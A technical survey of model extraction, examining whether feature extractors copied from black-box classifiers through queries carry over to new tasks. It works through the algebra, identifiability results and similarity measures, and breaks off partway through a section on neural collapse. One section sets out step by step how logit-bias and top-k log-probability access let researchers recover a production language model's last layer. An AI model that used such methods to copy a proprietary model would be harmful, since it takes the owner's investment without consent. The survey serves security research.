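# Whether feature extractors stolen from black-box classifiers transfer to new tasks

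## Classifiers, feature extractors and copying by query

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many companies keep their classifiers on their own servers and sell access by the query. A customer sends an input and receives a label, often with a probability. Model extraction, or model stealing, means using that access to build a copy. The attacker sends many inputs, records the answers and trains a new network to reproduce them. Researchers usually call the original the victim or the target. The copy has more names, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists eleven alternatives to "substitute".

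Most of this research measures whether the substitute gives the right labels, or the same labels as the victim. But a neural classifier also contains a more widely useful part, the feature extractor, which turns an input into a vector of numbers before the classifier assigns a class. An attacker who trains a substitute also gets a feature extractor, even if the victim never returned a feature vector. Good labels from the substitute do not show whether its vectors resemble the victim's, or whether they help with tasks the victim was not built for.

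### From photograph to label

Nearly every neural classifier computes its answer in the form

p(x) = softmax(W f(x) + b),

where x is the input, f is the feature extractor, and W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, the head.

A classifier with four classes (sparrow, eagle, car, truck) might receive a colour photograph of a sparrow, made up of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The feature extractor, which comprises every layer except the last, reduces them to a vector f(x) of, say, 512 numbers. W has one row of 512 weights for each class. To compute a class's logit, or raw score, the last layer multiplies that class's row by f(x) entry by entry, sums the products and adds the class's bias. If the four logits are 6, 3, −1 and −2, softmax raises e to the power of each and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.951 for sparrow, 0.047 for eagle, 0.0009 for car and 0.0003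 for truck.

The head in this example holds 2,052 numbers, while the feature extractor would typically hold millions. A head can only weigh features and add them up, so no choice of W can separate sparrows from eagles unless a flat boundary in feature space separates them. Training therefore has to shape f until such a boundary exists.

Because f and the head are easy to separate, engineers often keep f and replace the head. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), for example, makes text classifiers easier to explain by storing the output of a trained network's second-to-last layer for every training text and fitting simpler classifiers to those vectors. Researchers also replace the head to measure how useful the features are for a given task. They fit a new linear head, called a linear probe, to the frozen features using labelled examples of the task, and its accuracy indicates how useful the features are.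 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes become easier to separate linearly with each deeper layer. Low probe accuracy does not prove that the features lack the information needed for the task, since a more flexible classifier might still recover it.

### What an interface may return

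The owner decides how much of this computation leaves the server. For the sparrow photograph, the options look like this:

| The interface returns | The attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Feature vector | 512 numbers and no class |
| Logits | 6, 3, −1, −2 |
| Soft label (all probabilities) | 0.951, 0.047, 0.0009, 0.0003 |
| Top two classes with scores | sparrow 0.951, eagle 0.047 |
| Top class with score | sparrow 0.951 |
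| Hard label | sparrow |

An embedding service is an interface that returns the feature vector. As *StolenEncoder* (2022) describes it, customers send an image, receive its vector, may pay per query, and train their own classifiers on the vectors. An attacker can imitate these vectors directly, so a successful attack on an embedding service is only indirect evidence about attacks on classifiers that return predictions.

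The other five rows follow the levels of access that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Complete soft labels contain nearly the same information as logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that all classes share, so the gap between any two logits can be computed from the probabilities. Rounding loses more information. To two decimals, the probabilities become 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00, which no longer show that the photograph looked more like a car than a truck. A hard label also omits that eagle came second.

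Researchers found that they could infer the length of a language model's internal vectors from its log-probabilities, or from a setting that let customers shift individual logits. *From Models to Services* (2026) recounts that providers then restricted both features.

### How the copying works

The attack on commercial prediction services dates to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted them through the public interface as an outsider would. Some of the models were simple enough to solve by algebra. A logistic regression on d input numbers has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each returned confidence value gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 random queries are usually enough. On Amazon, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a digit classifier,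 and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. With only labels and no confidence values, they still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

A logistic regression is a head with no feature extractor, so an attacker who recovers its parameters has the whole model. Solving for a deep network's weights soon becomes impractical as the network grows, so attackers train a substitute instead.

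1. The attacker gathers inputs. They may come from the same source as the victim's training data, from the same subject area, from somewhere unrelated, or from an image generator.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim and stores each answer beside its input.
3. The attacker trains a network on the pairs, usually by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the victim's probability for class k and qₖ the substitute's. With hard labels, pₖ is 1 for the returned class and 0 for the rest.
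4. If the aim is the features, the attacker discards the substitute's head, keeps its feature extractor, and fits a new head to labelled examples of some other task.

Steps 1 to 3 cover almost all of the literature on stealing classifiers by query. Step 4 takes almost no effort, but its usefulness depends on what f learns in the first three steps.

### Four goals

An attacker can want the substitute to match the victim in several ways, and success at one says little about the others.

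Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's label, right or wrong:

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[substitute(xᵢ) = victim(xᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they do not. The two goals pull apart wherever the victim errs, because a faithful copy should repeat the error and an accurate one should correct it. Two models that are each right 90% of the time may agree on as few as 80% of inputs.

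High fidelity is also hard to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker the victim's starting weights and order of training examples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The two models still agreed on just 93.7% of test pictures and 65.7% of random-noise images. The remaining disagreement could come only from tiny numerical differences between runs on a graphics processor.

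Substitutes with the same fidelity to the victim can still differ from one another. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted classifiers for US census data and made thousands of variants of each substitute by switching off a few of its units at random. When predicting income, the variants mostly agreed with the victim on more than 85% of people, but even at the mildest settings a single variant could contradict the unaltered substitute on 8 to 10% of them. Because each variant was made from the substitute it was compared with, the figure is at best a rough guide to how much two attackers' copies would differ.

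Feature geometry is the arrangement of inputs in feature space: which photographs lie close together, which lie far apart, and which form clusters. A substitute matches the victim's geometry if its own vectors preserve that arrangement, which can be measured in several ways. Usefulness for a new task depends only on how well a new head, such as a linear probe, performs on the copied features. Features could therefore be excellent for a new task without resembling the victim's.

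A toy case shows how a substitute can achieve perfect accuracy and fidelity but fail at the rest. Suppose each feature vector has two numbers, and the victim sends each class to one corner of a square with corners at (±1, ±1): sparrows to the top left, eagles to the bottom left, cars to the top right and trucks to the bottom right. Suppose also that the head's row of weights for each class is five times that class's corner. A sparrow photograph then gets logits of 10 for sparrow, 0 for eagle, 0 for car and −10 for truck, which gives sparrow a probability of 0.9999.

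A substitute could swap the eagle and truck corners, along with the same two rows in its head. It would still label every photograph correctly, as the victim does, and with the same top probability. But sparrows lie nearer to eagles than to trucks in the victim's feature space, and nearer to trucks in the substitute's. An attacker who wants to tell birds from vehicles could do so with one vertical line on the victim's features. On the substitute's features, the birds sit at opposite corners and the vehicles at the other two, so no straight line gets more than three corners right. With classes of equal size, a linear probe scores 100% on the victim's features and 75% on the substitute's.

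The two models differ only in the tiny probabilities they give to unlikely classes. For a sparrow photograph, the victim gives eagle a probability of about 0.00005 and truck about two in a billion, and the substitute gives the reverse. Hard labels don't reveal this difference, and it barely affects the cross-entropy loss when training on soft labels. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if there are more classes than features, two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, while no linear map carries one set of features onto the other. Their proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. They did, however, find markedly dissimilar features among some networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10,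 a standard set of small photographs.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) later reported a result close to the toy case in knowledge distillation, where a student network is trained on a teacher's outputs. The experiment used synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each also annotated with one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The teacher classified 91% of test pictures correctly, and a linear probe on its features identified the attribute correctly for 92%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities under KL divergence reached 93% on the classes, but a probe on its features reached only 6% on the attributes, where guessing would give 3%. Students trained to match the teacher's logits reached 92% on the classes and 72 to 75% on the attributes.

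These accuracies imply that the first student and its teacher gave the same class for at least 84% of the pictures. The student was therefore a fair copy by the usual standards, but it had lost almost everything else that the probe could recover. The setting was extreme because the teacher had been trained on the attribute annotations as well as the classes, and its feature vectors held only ten numbers. The loss might be smaller for an ordinary victim, which has no such second task. Still, the student was given every class probability, which is more than many interfaces return.

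The field's standard measures would not detect a failure of this kind. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found three common measures of success: accuracy, fidelity and transferability. Transferability here concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, rather than new tasks. It is the share of adversarial examples made against the substitute that also fool the victim. None of the three measures tests the feature vectors or uses a new task. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers' goals ranging from replicating the victim's function to recovering its parameters, architecture or training data, but does not mention reusing its features elsewhere.

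For owners, though, reuse may be the costliest outcome. Tramèr and colleagues described avoiding query charges as one motive for copying a model. When a customer does this and stops paying, the owner loses income from one service and can at least estimate how much. If the copied feature extractor works on other tasks, the loss is no longer limited to that service. The owner of a bird classifier can charge for identifying birds, but not for a plumage catalogue or a wildlife-camera filter that someone else builds on the copied features, and may never learn that they exist. More of the owner's original investment is also at stake, because good general features come from large training sets. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the victim model had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs.

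It is harder to tell how much of that investment a thief obtains, because many substitutes start from a pretrained model that already has useful features before the first query. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, 29 do not state whether their substitutes did.

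## What a classifier's outputs reveal about its features

The shape of the victim classifier's head limits how much of the feature vector can reach an attacker, because every output passes through the head. This limit is algebraic and applies before any training starts, so it partly determines how much the attacker obtains.

### At most K − 1 directions

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^c, and that factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. Logits of 6, 3, −1 and −2 therefore give the same probabilities as 106, 103, 99 and 98. For K classes, complete soft labels at full precision give the attacker K − 1 independent gaps, for example each class's logit minus the first:

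zₖ − z₁ = (wₖ − w₁)·f(x) + (bₖ − b₁), for k = 2, …, K,

where wₖ is the head's row of weights for class k and bₖ its bias. Each gap measures the feature vector along one direction, wₖ − w₁. Together these directions span at most K − 1 of the d dimensions of feature space. A change to f(x) at right angles to all of them leaves every probability as it was. A sparrow classifier with four classes and 512 features thus exposes at most three directions, and at least 509 have no effect on its answers.

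A case with three classes and three features is small enough to check by hand. Let the head's rows be (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), with no biases, and take three inputs:

| Input | Features | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| b | (2, 1, 5) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| c | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |

In feature space, a is 2 away from c and 5 away from b, so c is its nearest neighbour. But a and b give identical outputs, so an attacker who judged by outputs would put them in the same place. The third feature might record whether a photograph was taken in a forest or a city. A linear probe on the victim's features could read it, but an attacker could not recover it from the outputs with any number of queries, because the head multiplies that feature by zero. Subtracting one class's row from every row leaves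 the probabilities unchanged, so any head can be rewritten with a row of zeros, and the one in this example is not a special case.

The outputs expose fewer directions than the bound allows if some of the differences between rows are combinations of others. A hard label shows only which of K regions of feature space contains the input. Querying a second victim with different classes can expose additional directions.

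The ceiling matters only when it is lower than the network's number of features. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier trained on it can expose up to 999 directions. That is more than the 512 features of ResNet-18, a common image network, but fewer than half of the 2,048 features of the larger ResNet-50. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, either network exposes at most nine directions.

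Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, worked out what two models with identical outputs must share when only part of each model's feature space affects the logits. They wrote about language models, but the algebra applies to any classifier with a linear head. Two models give the same probabilities on every input exactly when an invertible linear map connects their features after projection onto that part. The full feature vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and their components outside that part can differ in any way.

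In the three-class example, a substitute could therefore match the victim's outputs perfectly with only two features, or with a third feature that held random noise. A probe for a new task is sure to carry over to the substitute only if it relies on directions that the victim's head also uses. A bird classifier's head might well use beak shape, which would help with a new task such as predicting diet, but it is less likely to use the background.

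### When the classes outnumber the features

With enough classes, the outputs no longer hide any feature directions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models then have equal outputs, their features are related by an invertible linear map. Their theorem assumes a diversity condition, which requires d pairs of classes for which the d differences between the paired rows of weights are linearly independent in both models. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can meet this condition only if K is at least d + 1.

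The proof takes a few lines. Let f, w and b belong to the victim, and f′, w′ and b′ to a substitute that gives the same probabilities on every input. The ratio of the probabilities of classes i and j is then the same in both models, and the softmax totals cancel from it. Leaving out the biases for a moment, the logarithm of that ratio gives

(w′ᵢ − w′ⱼ)·f′(x) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·f(x).

Stacking d such equations, one for each chosen pair, gives L′f′(x) = Lf(x), where the rows of L and L′ are the differences between weights. Diversity makes both matrices invertible, so

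f′(x) = A f(x), with A = L′⁻¹L.

The matrix A is the same for every input. Biases add at most a fixed shift, which doesn't change the distances between points.

If the substitute's features are A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix and f(x) are the original features, then any linear classifier on one set of features has an equivalent on the other. Suppose a probe for a new task scores inputs by v·f(x) + c. A probe on the substitute's features with weights A⁻ᵀv and the same constant gives exactly the same scores, since (A⁻ᵀv)·(A f(x)) = v·f(x). So any two groups of inputs that a flat boundary separates in one space can also be separated by a flat boundary in the other.

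Distances have no such protection. For any two feature vectors u and v,

σ_min ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖Au − Av‖ ≤ σ_max ‖u − v‖,

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of A, the factors by which it stretches space along its least and most stretched axes. Take one point at the origin, a second at (1, 0) and a third at (0, 3). The second is the origin's nearest neighbour. If A multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, the distances from the origin become 10 and 0.3, and the third point is now the nearest. The substitute's head can cancel the change by dividing its weights by the same factors, so no query would detect it.

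Even with unlimited queries at full precision, an attacker therefore cannot determine which inputs are neighbours in the victim's feature space, or which clusters a distance-based method would find there. Whitening, which rescales a set of vectors to have equal variance in every direction, would make the two models' features match up to a rotation, but it would also erase the relative scales on which the victim's distances depended. Scale can also affect probes. Engineers usually penalise large weights when they have few labelled examples, which makes a feature that A has shrunk harder to use because it needs a larger weight.

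Roeder and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to the theorem's conclusion. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear transformations of two sets of features that make them as correlated as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is an invertible linear transform of the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, two networks with different random starting weights learned features that were nearly linearly related after about 4,000 training steps. In a second experiment, networks learned to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 pictures. Their features became more alike with more training data or wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Across four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last layer's features were more strongly related than those of three earlier layers.

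The experiments show that networks trained separately on similar data can approach the linear relation, but they do not test substitutes, because none of these networks was trained on another's outputs. The theorem may also not apply to ordinary image classifiers, since Nielsen and colleagues caution that its requirement on the number of classes can be restrictive for them.

### Nearly equal outputs

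A real substitute never matches its victim exactly, and the theorem does not degrade gracefully. The square of sparrows, eagles, cars and trucks already showed how two models with nearly the same probabilities can arrange their features differently. The 2025 proof by Nielsen and colleagues generalises that trick:

1. Give every class a row of weights of the same length ρ, each pointing in a different direction, and let each input's feature vector point most nearly along the row of its own class.
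2. Build a second model by permuting the rows among the classes. Move each cluster of inputs along with its row, so that every input keeps its angle to its own class's row.
3. Increase ρ. The features stay where they are, but both models grow more confident, and their disagreement shrinks into ever smaller probabilities.

In the square example, the KL divergence between victim and substitute is about 0.00045. Doubling all the head's weights cuts it to about 0.00000004 without moving any feature vector, so the two arrangements are as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues ran the same check on simulated models. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of features never exceeded 0.001.

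KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each class by its probability. In the square, the two models' tiny probabilities for eagle, given a sparrow photograph, hardly affect the divergence, but their logarithms differ by 10. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined the log-likelihood variance distance, which compares log-probabilities. For each class, they divide each model's log-probabilities over many inputs by the spread of that model's log-ratio between the class and a reference class, then measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies from input to input. A matching term compares classes for a fixed input, and two terms with very small weight compare the scaling factors. The distance is the largest of these values.

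Models that are close under this distance also have similar features, after each model's features are multiplied by its own matrix of class differences. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between these multiplied features, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of features. This guarantee is weak in practice. With 512 features, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 0.001, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the paper were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

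Those networks had only two features each, so their clusters could be plotted. In one training run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This looks like the permutation in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is too large for their outputs to count as nearly equal.

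Larger networks may avoid some of this. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. The wider networks were closer to one another under the new distance and had more similar features. Results on two-dimensional toy data are weak evidence about networks that classify photographs, but Roeder and colleagues saw the same trend when they widened their networks.

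In 2026 Nielsen and colleagues proposed a simpler distance, D, the root-mean-square gap between two models' logits after shifting each set to average zero. They proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. A direction that barely affects the logits makes μ small and the guarantee poor. They also showed why a small KL divergence is not a substitute for a small D. If neither model ever gives a class a probability below τ, then D² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. For τ = 0.001 the multiplier is about 191,000, so even a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that D² is below 191. Confident classifiers often give unlikely classes far smaller probabilities than that.

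In their bird experiment, a student kept its teacher's classes but lost the attributes. Something similar happened on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when they gave teachers and students 50 features each. Students trained on KL divergence reached 48% accuracy and a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, while students trained to match logits reached 49% and about 0.77. On the bird pictures and on synthetic data, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The students trained on KL divergence could therefore have done better on their own loss, so some of their failure may come from the way training proceeds.

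An attacker with complete, unrounded soft labels can use the better loss, but that loss relies on small probabilities, which rounding removes. Nielsen and colleagues note that matching these probabilities can also make the student model worse if the teacher's scores for unlikely classes are mostly noise.

### Recovering a language model's last layer

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token as a candidate for what comes next. Its vocabulary often has tens of thousands of tokens, while its feature vectors have a few thousand numbers, so the number of classes, K, is far larger than the feature dimension, d. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this imbalance to recover the heads of commercial models by algebra.

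Suppose first that the interface returns all the logits. The attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than d, and stacks the returned logit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is the head W multiplied by a feature vector, so Q = WH, where H holds the n unknown feature vectors. Q therefore has rank at most d. It has d large singular values followed by a sharp drop, and counting the large ones gives the number of features. The same decomposition, Q = UΣVᵀ, gives a matrix UΣ equal to WG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. The unknown G is the linear ambiguity from the identifiability theorem.

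Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The attacker could add a large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five beside the token that normally came first. Subtracting that token's log-probability and the known bias from each of the other four values gave their original logits relative to that token's logit. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary recovered the whole vector.

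With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues spent about $1 to find that OpenAI's model ada had 1,024 features, and $4 to recover its whole head. For babbage, which had 2,048 features, the costs were $2 and $12. OpenAI confirmed the sizes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the heads of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 features.

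The method counts the dimensions a model uses, which may be fewer than it has. It returned 757 for the small version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model itself.

An attacker who wants features can use the recovered head, WG, to solve for G⁻¹f(x) from the logits for a new input. This is the victim's own feature vector up to a linear map. An interface that returns precise logits for more classes than the model has features is therefore close to an embedding service. However, the attacker must still query the victim for each vector and does not have the extractor that produced it. To get an extractor, the attacker must train a substitute, now with feature vectors as targets instead of class probabilities.

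Providers later restricted their interfaces, but an attacker can still learn a model's size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents a method that infers the number of features, depth and parameter count from weaker access to probabilities than any earlier method needed. These figures do not give the attacker the model's feature vectors.

Even a short list of logits can carry information unrelated to the query. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained probes on the top logits of language models to predict attributes that the query had not mentioned, including background details. The probes still predicted many of these attributes better than chance under conditions that imitated real interfaces, several of which return the top 20. Because a language model's vocabulary is so large, its logits expose feature directions that cover much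 more than one task. The logits of a ten-class classifier are unlikely to do this.

### From a linear map to a rotation

Most current language models also have a normalisation layer just before the head that scales every feature vector to the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. The head stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, and every logit vector lies on its surface. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains geometrically how this narrows the ambiguity. Fitting the ellipsoid to enough logit vectors shows how far the head stretches each axis. The attacker can then undo the stretching, which reduces the unknown matrix G to a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

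Because a rotation preserves distances, an attacker who recovered the victim's normalised features up to a rotation would know exactly which queried inputs lie near each other in that feature space. The identifiability theorem alone could not provide this. The attacker cannot determine the rotation itself, because rotating all the features and rotating the head to compensate gives the same logits for every input.

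Khilar checked the recovery on a toy model with 64 features. The recovery needs a clear drop in the singular values and inputs varied enough to determine the whole ellipsoid. Adding random noise to the logits increased the error in the recovered head in proportion to the noise, but the feature count was still right when the noise was as large as the logits.

The larger obstacle is the number of queries and the computing time required. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated that for d features, the queries needed grow roughly as d³ log d and the time to fit the ellipsoid as d⁶. They fitted the ellipsoid for a model with one million parameters and 64 features. Going from 64 to 4,096 features would multiply the fitting time by about 69 billion. The method also would not work on many image classifiers, because it needs features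 that lie on a sphere. ResNets, for example, average their features over the picture before the head and do not scale them to a common length.

The algebra also applies only to the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, and Khilar argues that the outputs often do not determine the weights there. In a second toy model, the inputs occupy only 8 of 64 dimensions and pass through a hidden layer of 32 units. The first weight matrix has 32 × 64 = 2,048 entries. Weights that act on the 56 unused dimensions always multiply zero, so 32 × 56 = 1,792 degrees of freedom, or 87.5%, can change without affecting the outputs. The outputs do not determine the width of the hidden layer either, since adding two units that cancel each other leaves them unchanged.

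The toy model relies on classical results, and Khilar leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for realistic architectures. The limit is also less serious for someone stealing features than for someone stealing weights, because the undetermined weights don't affect the feature vector of any input the toy model can receive. They would matter if a new task had inputs that used the other 56 dimensions, since the victim's answers would have given the attacker no evidence about how the victim's extractor handles those dimensions.

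### When the extractor is public

The algebra becomes much easier if the attacker already has the feature extractor. Companies often build a classifier by adding a small head to a public pretrained model. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021), using BERT, a public language model that turns text into feature vectors. The attacker knows which version of BERT the victim started from but doesn't know the head.

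If the victim's owner froze BERT and trained only the head, the attacker can compute f(x) for any text without querying the victim. The only unknowns in the equation for the logit gaps are then the weights and biases. Each gap has d + 1 unknowns, d weight differences and one bias difference. Each query gives one equation for every gap, so d + 1 queries are enough in principle, regardless of the number of classes. Extra queries guard against numerical error. The attacker sets the first class's weights and bias to zero, which softmax allows, and solves for the rest by least squares.

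With about twice as many queries as features, or 1,536 for a version of BERT with 768 features, the copies matched the original models on every test input. This held for a two-class task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, and a three-class task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary sentences from the task worked as queries, so the attack could look like normal use.

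The two-class victim exposes one direction out of 768. The attacker still gets a perfect copy, including the features, because the other 767 directions were already public. The attacker stole only the head and took no features from the victim, so perfect fidelity doesn't measure how many features were stolen.

The result weakens when the owner also adjusts BERT's weights during training. The public features then only approximate the victim's, and agreement fell as higher learning rates moved the owner's extractor further from its starting point. On the two-class task at the highest rate tested, 1,821 queries gave agreement about 10% below that of a substitute trained in the usual way on 67,349 queries. The algebra did poorly on the three-class task and improved only slowly with more queries.

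Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They first trained a substitute, starting from public BERT, on the victim's soft labels, and then used the same labels to solve for a new head on the substitute's features. When the query budget was large enough, this almost always beat training alone, by up to 3% in accuracy and 4% in agreement. The second step improves only the head, so any information about how the owner had changed the extractor came from training.

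### Why a substitute may hold more

The K − 1 bound limits what can be read directly from the outputs, but a network trained to reproduce them can still learn more than K − 1 features. A victim that only separates birds from vehicles returns a single independent number per photograph. To predict that number for thousands of photographs, a substitute may need to detect feathers, beaks, wheels and windscreens in its earlier layers. Its feature vector may have 512 entries, and a new task can use any of them.

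Inputs a and b in the three-class example show the same thing on a small scale. The victim returns identical outputs for them, but they are different photographs, and the attacker has both. A substitute that starts from a pretrained model may already distinguish a forest from a city, and training on the victim's outputs need not destroy that ability. Its features could then separate a from b even though the victim's outputs do not. The separation would come from the substitute's architecture, its starting weights and the attacker's photographs, and it need not resemble the separation in the victim's features.

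The identifiability results cover only the features that feed the head, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. How much of the victim's arrangement of features a substitute acquires in practice has to be measured.

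## Whether distances and clusters survive the copying

To compare a substitute's features with its victim's, an evaluator runs the same n inputs through both feature extractors and gets two lists of n vectors. The usual measures compare relations among the inputs, such as which photographs lie close together. Comparing the vectors entry by entry wouldn't work, because feature 17 of one network has no particular relation to feature 17 of the other, and the vectors may differ in length. The test requires the victim's feature vectors, so researchers who train their own victims can run it, but an outside attacker can't.

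### Measures of similarity

A simple measure is the rank correlation of pairwise distances. The evaluator computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each space and correlates the two lists by rank. The result is 1 if both spaces put the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest. Because only the order counts, one space can shrink small distances and exaggerate large ones without lowering the score. Most pairs also come from different classes (about 90% with ten classes of equal size), so the score can be high even if the order within every class is wrong.

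Neighbour overlap measures how well small distances are preserved. For each input, the evaluator lists the k nearest neighbours in each space, then averages the fraction that the two lists share across inputs. This leaves out everything beyond the k-th neighbour, including the relative positions of whole clusters.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs at once. The evaluator subtracts the mean feature vector in each space and fills an n × n table with the dot product of every pair of vectors. If K is the victim's table and K′ the substitute's, then

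CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, each read as one long vector. It ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. Uneven stretching does lower it, whereas the mean canonical correlation ignores any invertible linear map. CKA's weakness is that the directions with the most variance dominate the tables, so it can miss changes in the others.

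The last approach tests clusters. The evaluator runs a clustering algorithm on the features and compares its clusters with known groups, often using the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E).

S is the number of pairs of inputs that lie together in both groupings. E is the number expected by chance for groups of those sizes, and M is the average of the number of pairs that lie together in each grouping. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides the information that the two groupings share by the average of their entropies. It runs from 0 to 1 but has no correction for chance, so splitting the data into many small clusters can inflate it. Neither score uses distances once the clusters are fixed, and both depend on the number of clusters the evaluator chooses.

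Six photographs are enough to show how far these measures can disagree. Suppose each network has a single feature, and the substitute swaps two photographs within each class:

| Photograph | Victim's feature | Substitute's feature |
|---|---|---|
| A, male sparrow | 0 | 0 |
| B, male sparrow | 1 | 3 |
| C, female sparrow | 3 | 1 |
| D, red truck | 10 | 10 |
| E, red truck | 11 | 13 |
| F, white truck | 13 | 11 |

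A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters separates the sparrows from the trucks in both spaces. Both groupings put the same 6 of the 15 pairs together, so the adjusted Rand index is 1. But the nearest neighbours all differ. For A, B and C, they are B, A and B in the victim's space and C, C and A in the substitute's. The trucks' nearest neighbours all change too, so the overlap is 0 out of 6. Random guessing would get about one in five right.

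The damage shows up with four clusters. The victim's features give {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} and {F}, which match the groups by sex and colour. The substitute's features give {A, C}, {B}, {D, F} and {E}. Each grouping puts two pairs together, but no pair is together in both, so S = 0, M = 2 and E = 2 × 2/15 = 0.27. The index is −0.15, slightly worse than chance.

The other two measures barely reflect the problem. The rank correlation of the 15 distances is 0.73. With one feature, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.90 here. If the trucks were 90 units further away in both spaces, CKA would rise to 0.999, but the neighbour overlap would still be zero. CKA can therefore be close to 1 just because both networks separate the same classes.

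Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* that even a CKA loss of zero does not capture the structure of a teacher's features. They prefer two other training targets: the Procrustes distance, which is the gap that remains after rotating one set of vectors as close as possible to the other, and a direct comparison of the tables of dot products. These targets improved distilled language models by up to 2 percentage points. The objection is less serious when CKA is used for measurement on a fixed set of inputs, because a CKA of exactly 1 means that all distances match, up to a common scale factor. Values just below 1 give much less assurance, as the six photographs show.

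### What training does to the classes

Classifier training pulls the members of each class together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed this process in three families of image network on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training pictures, and watched the last layer's features settle into a rigid pattern that they called neural collapse:

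1. The features of all training pictures in a class shrink towards one point, the class mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and from one another. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, seen from the centre, approaches −1/(K − 1), which spreads them as widely as possible.
3. Each class's row of weights in the head lines up with the class mean.
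4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

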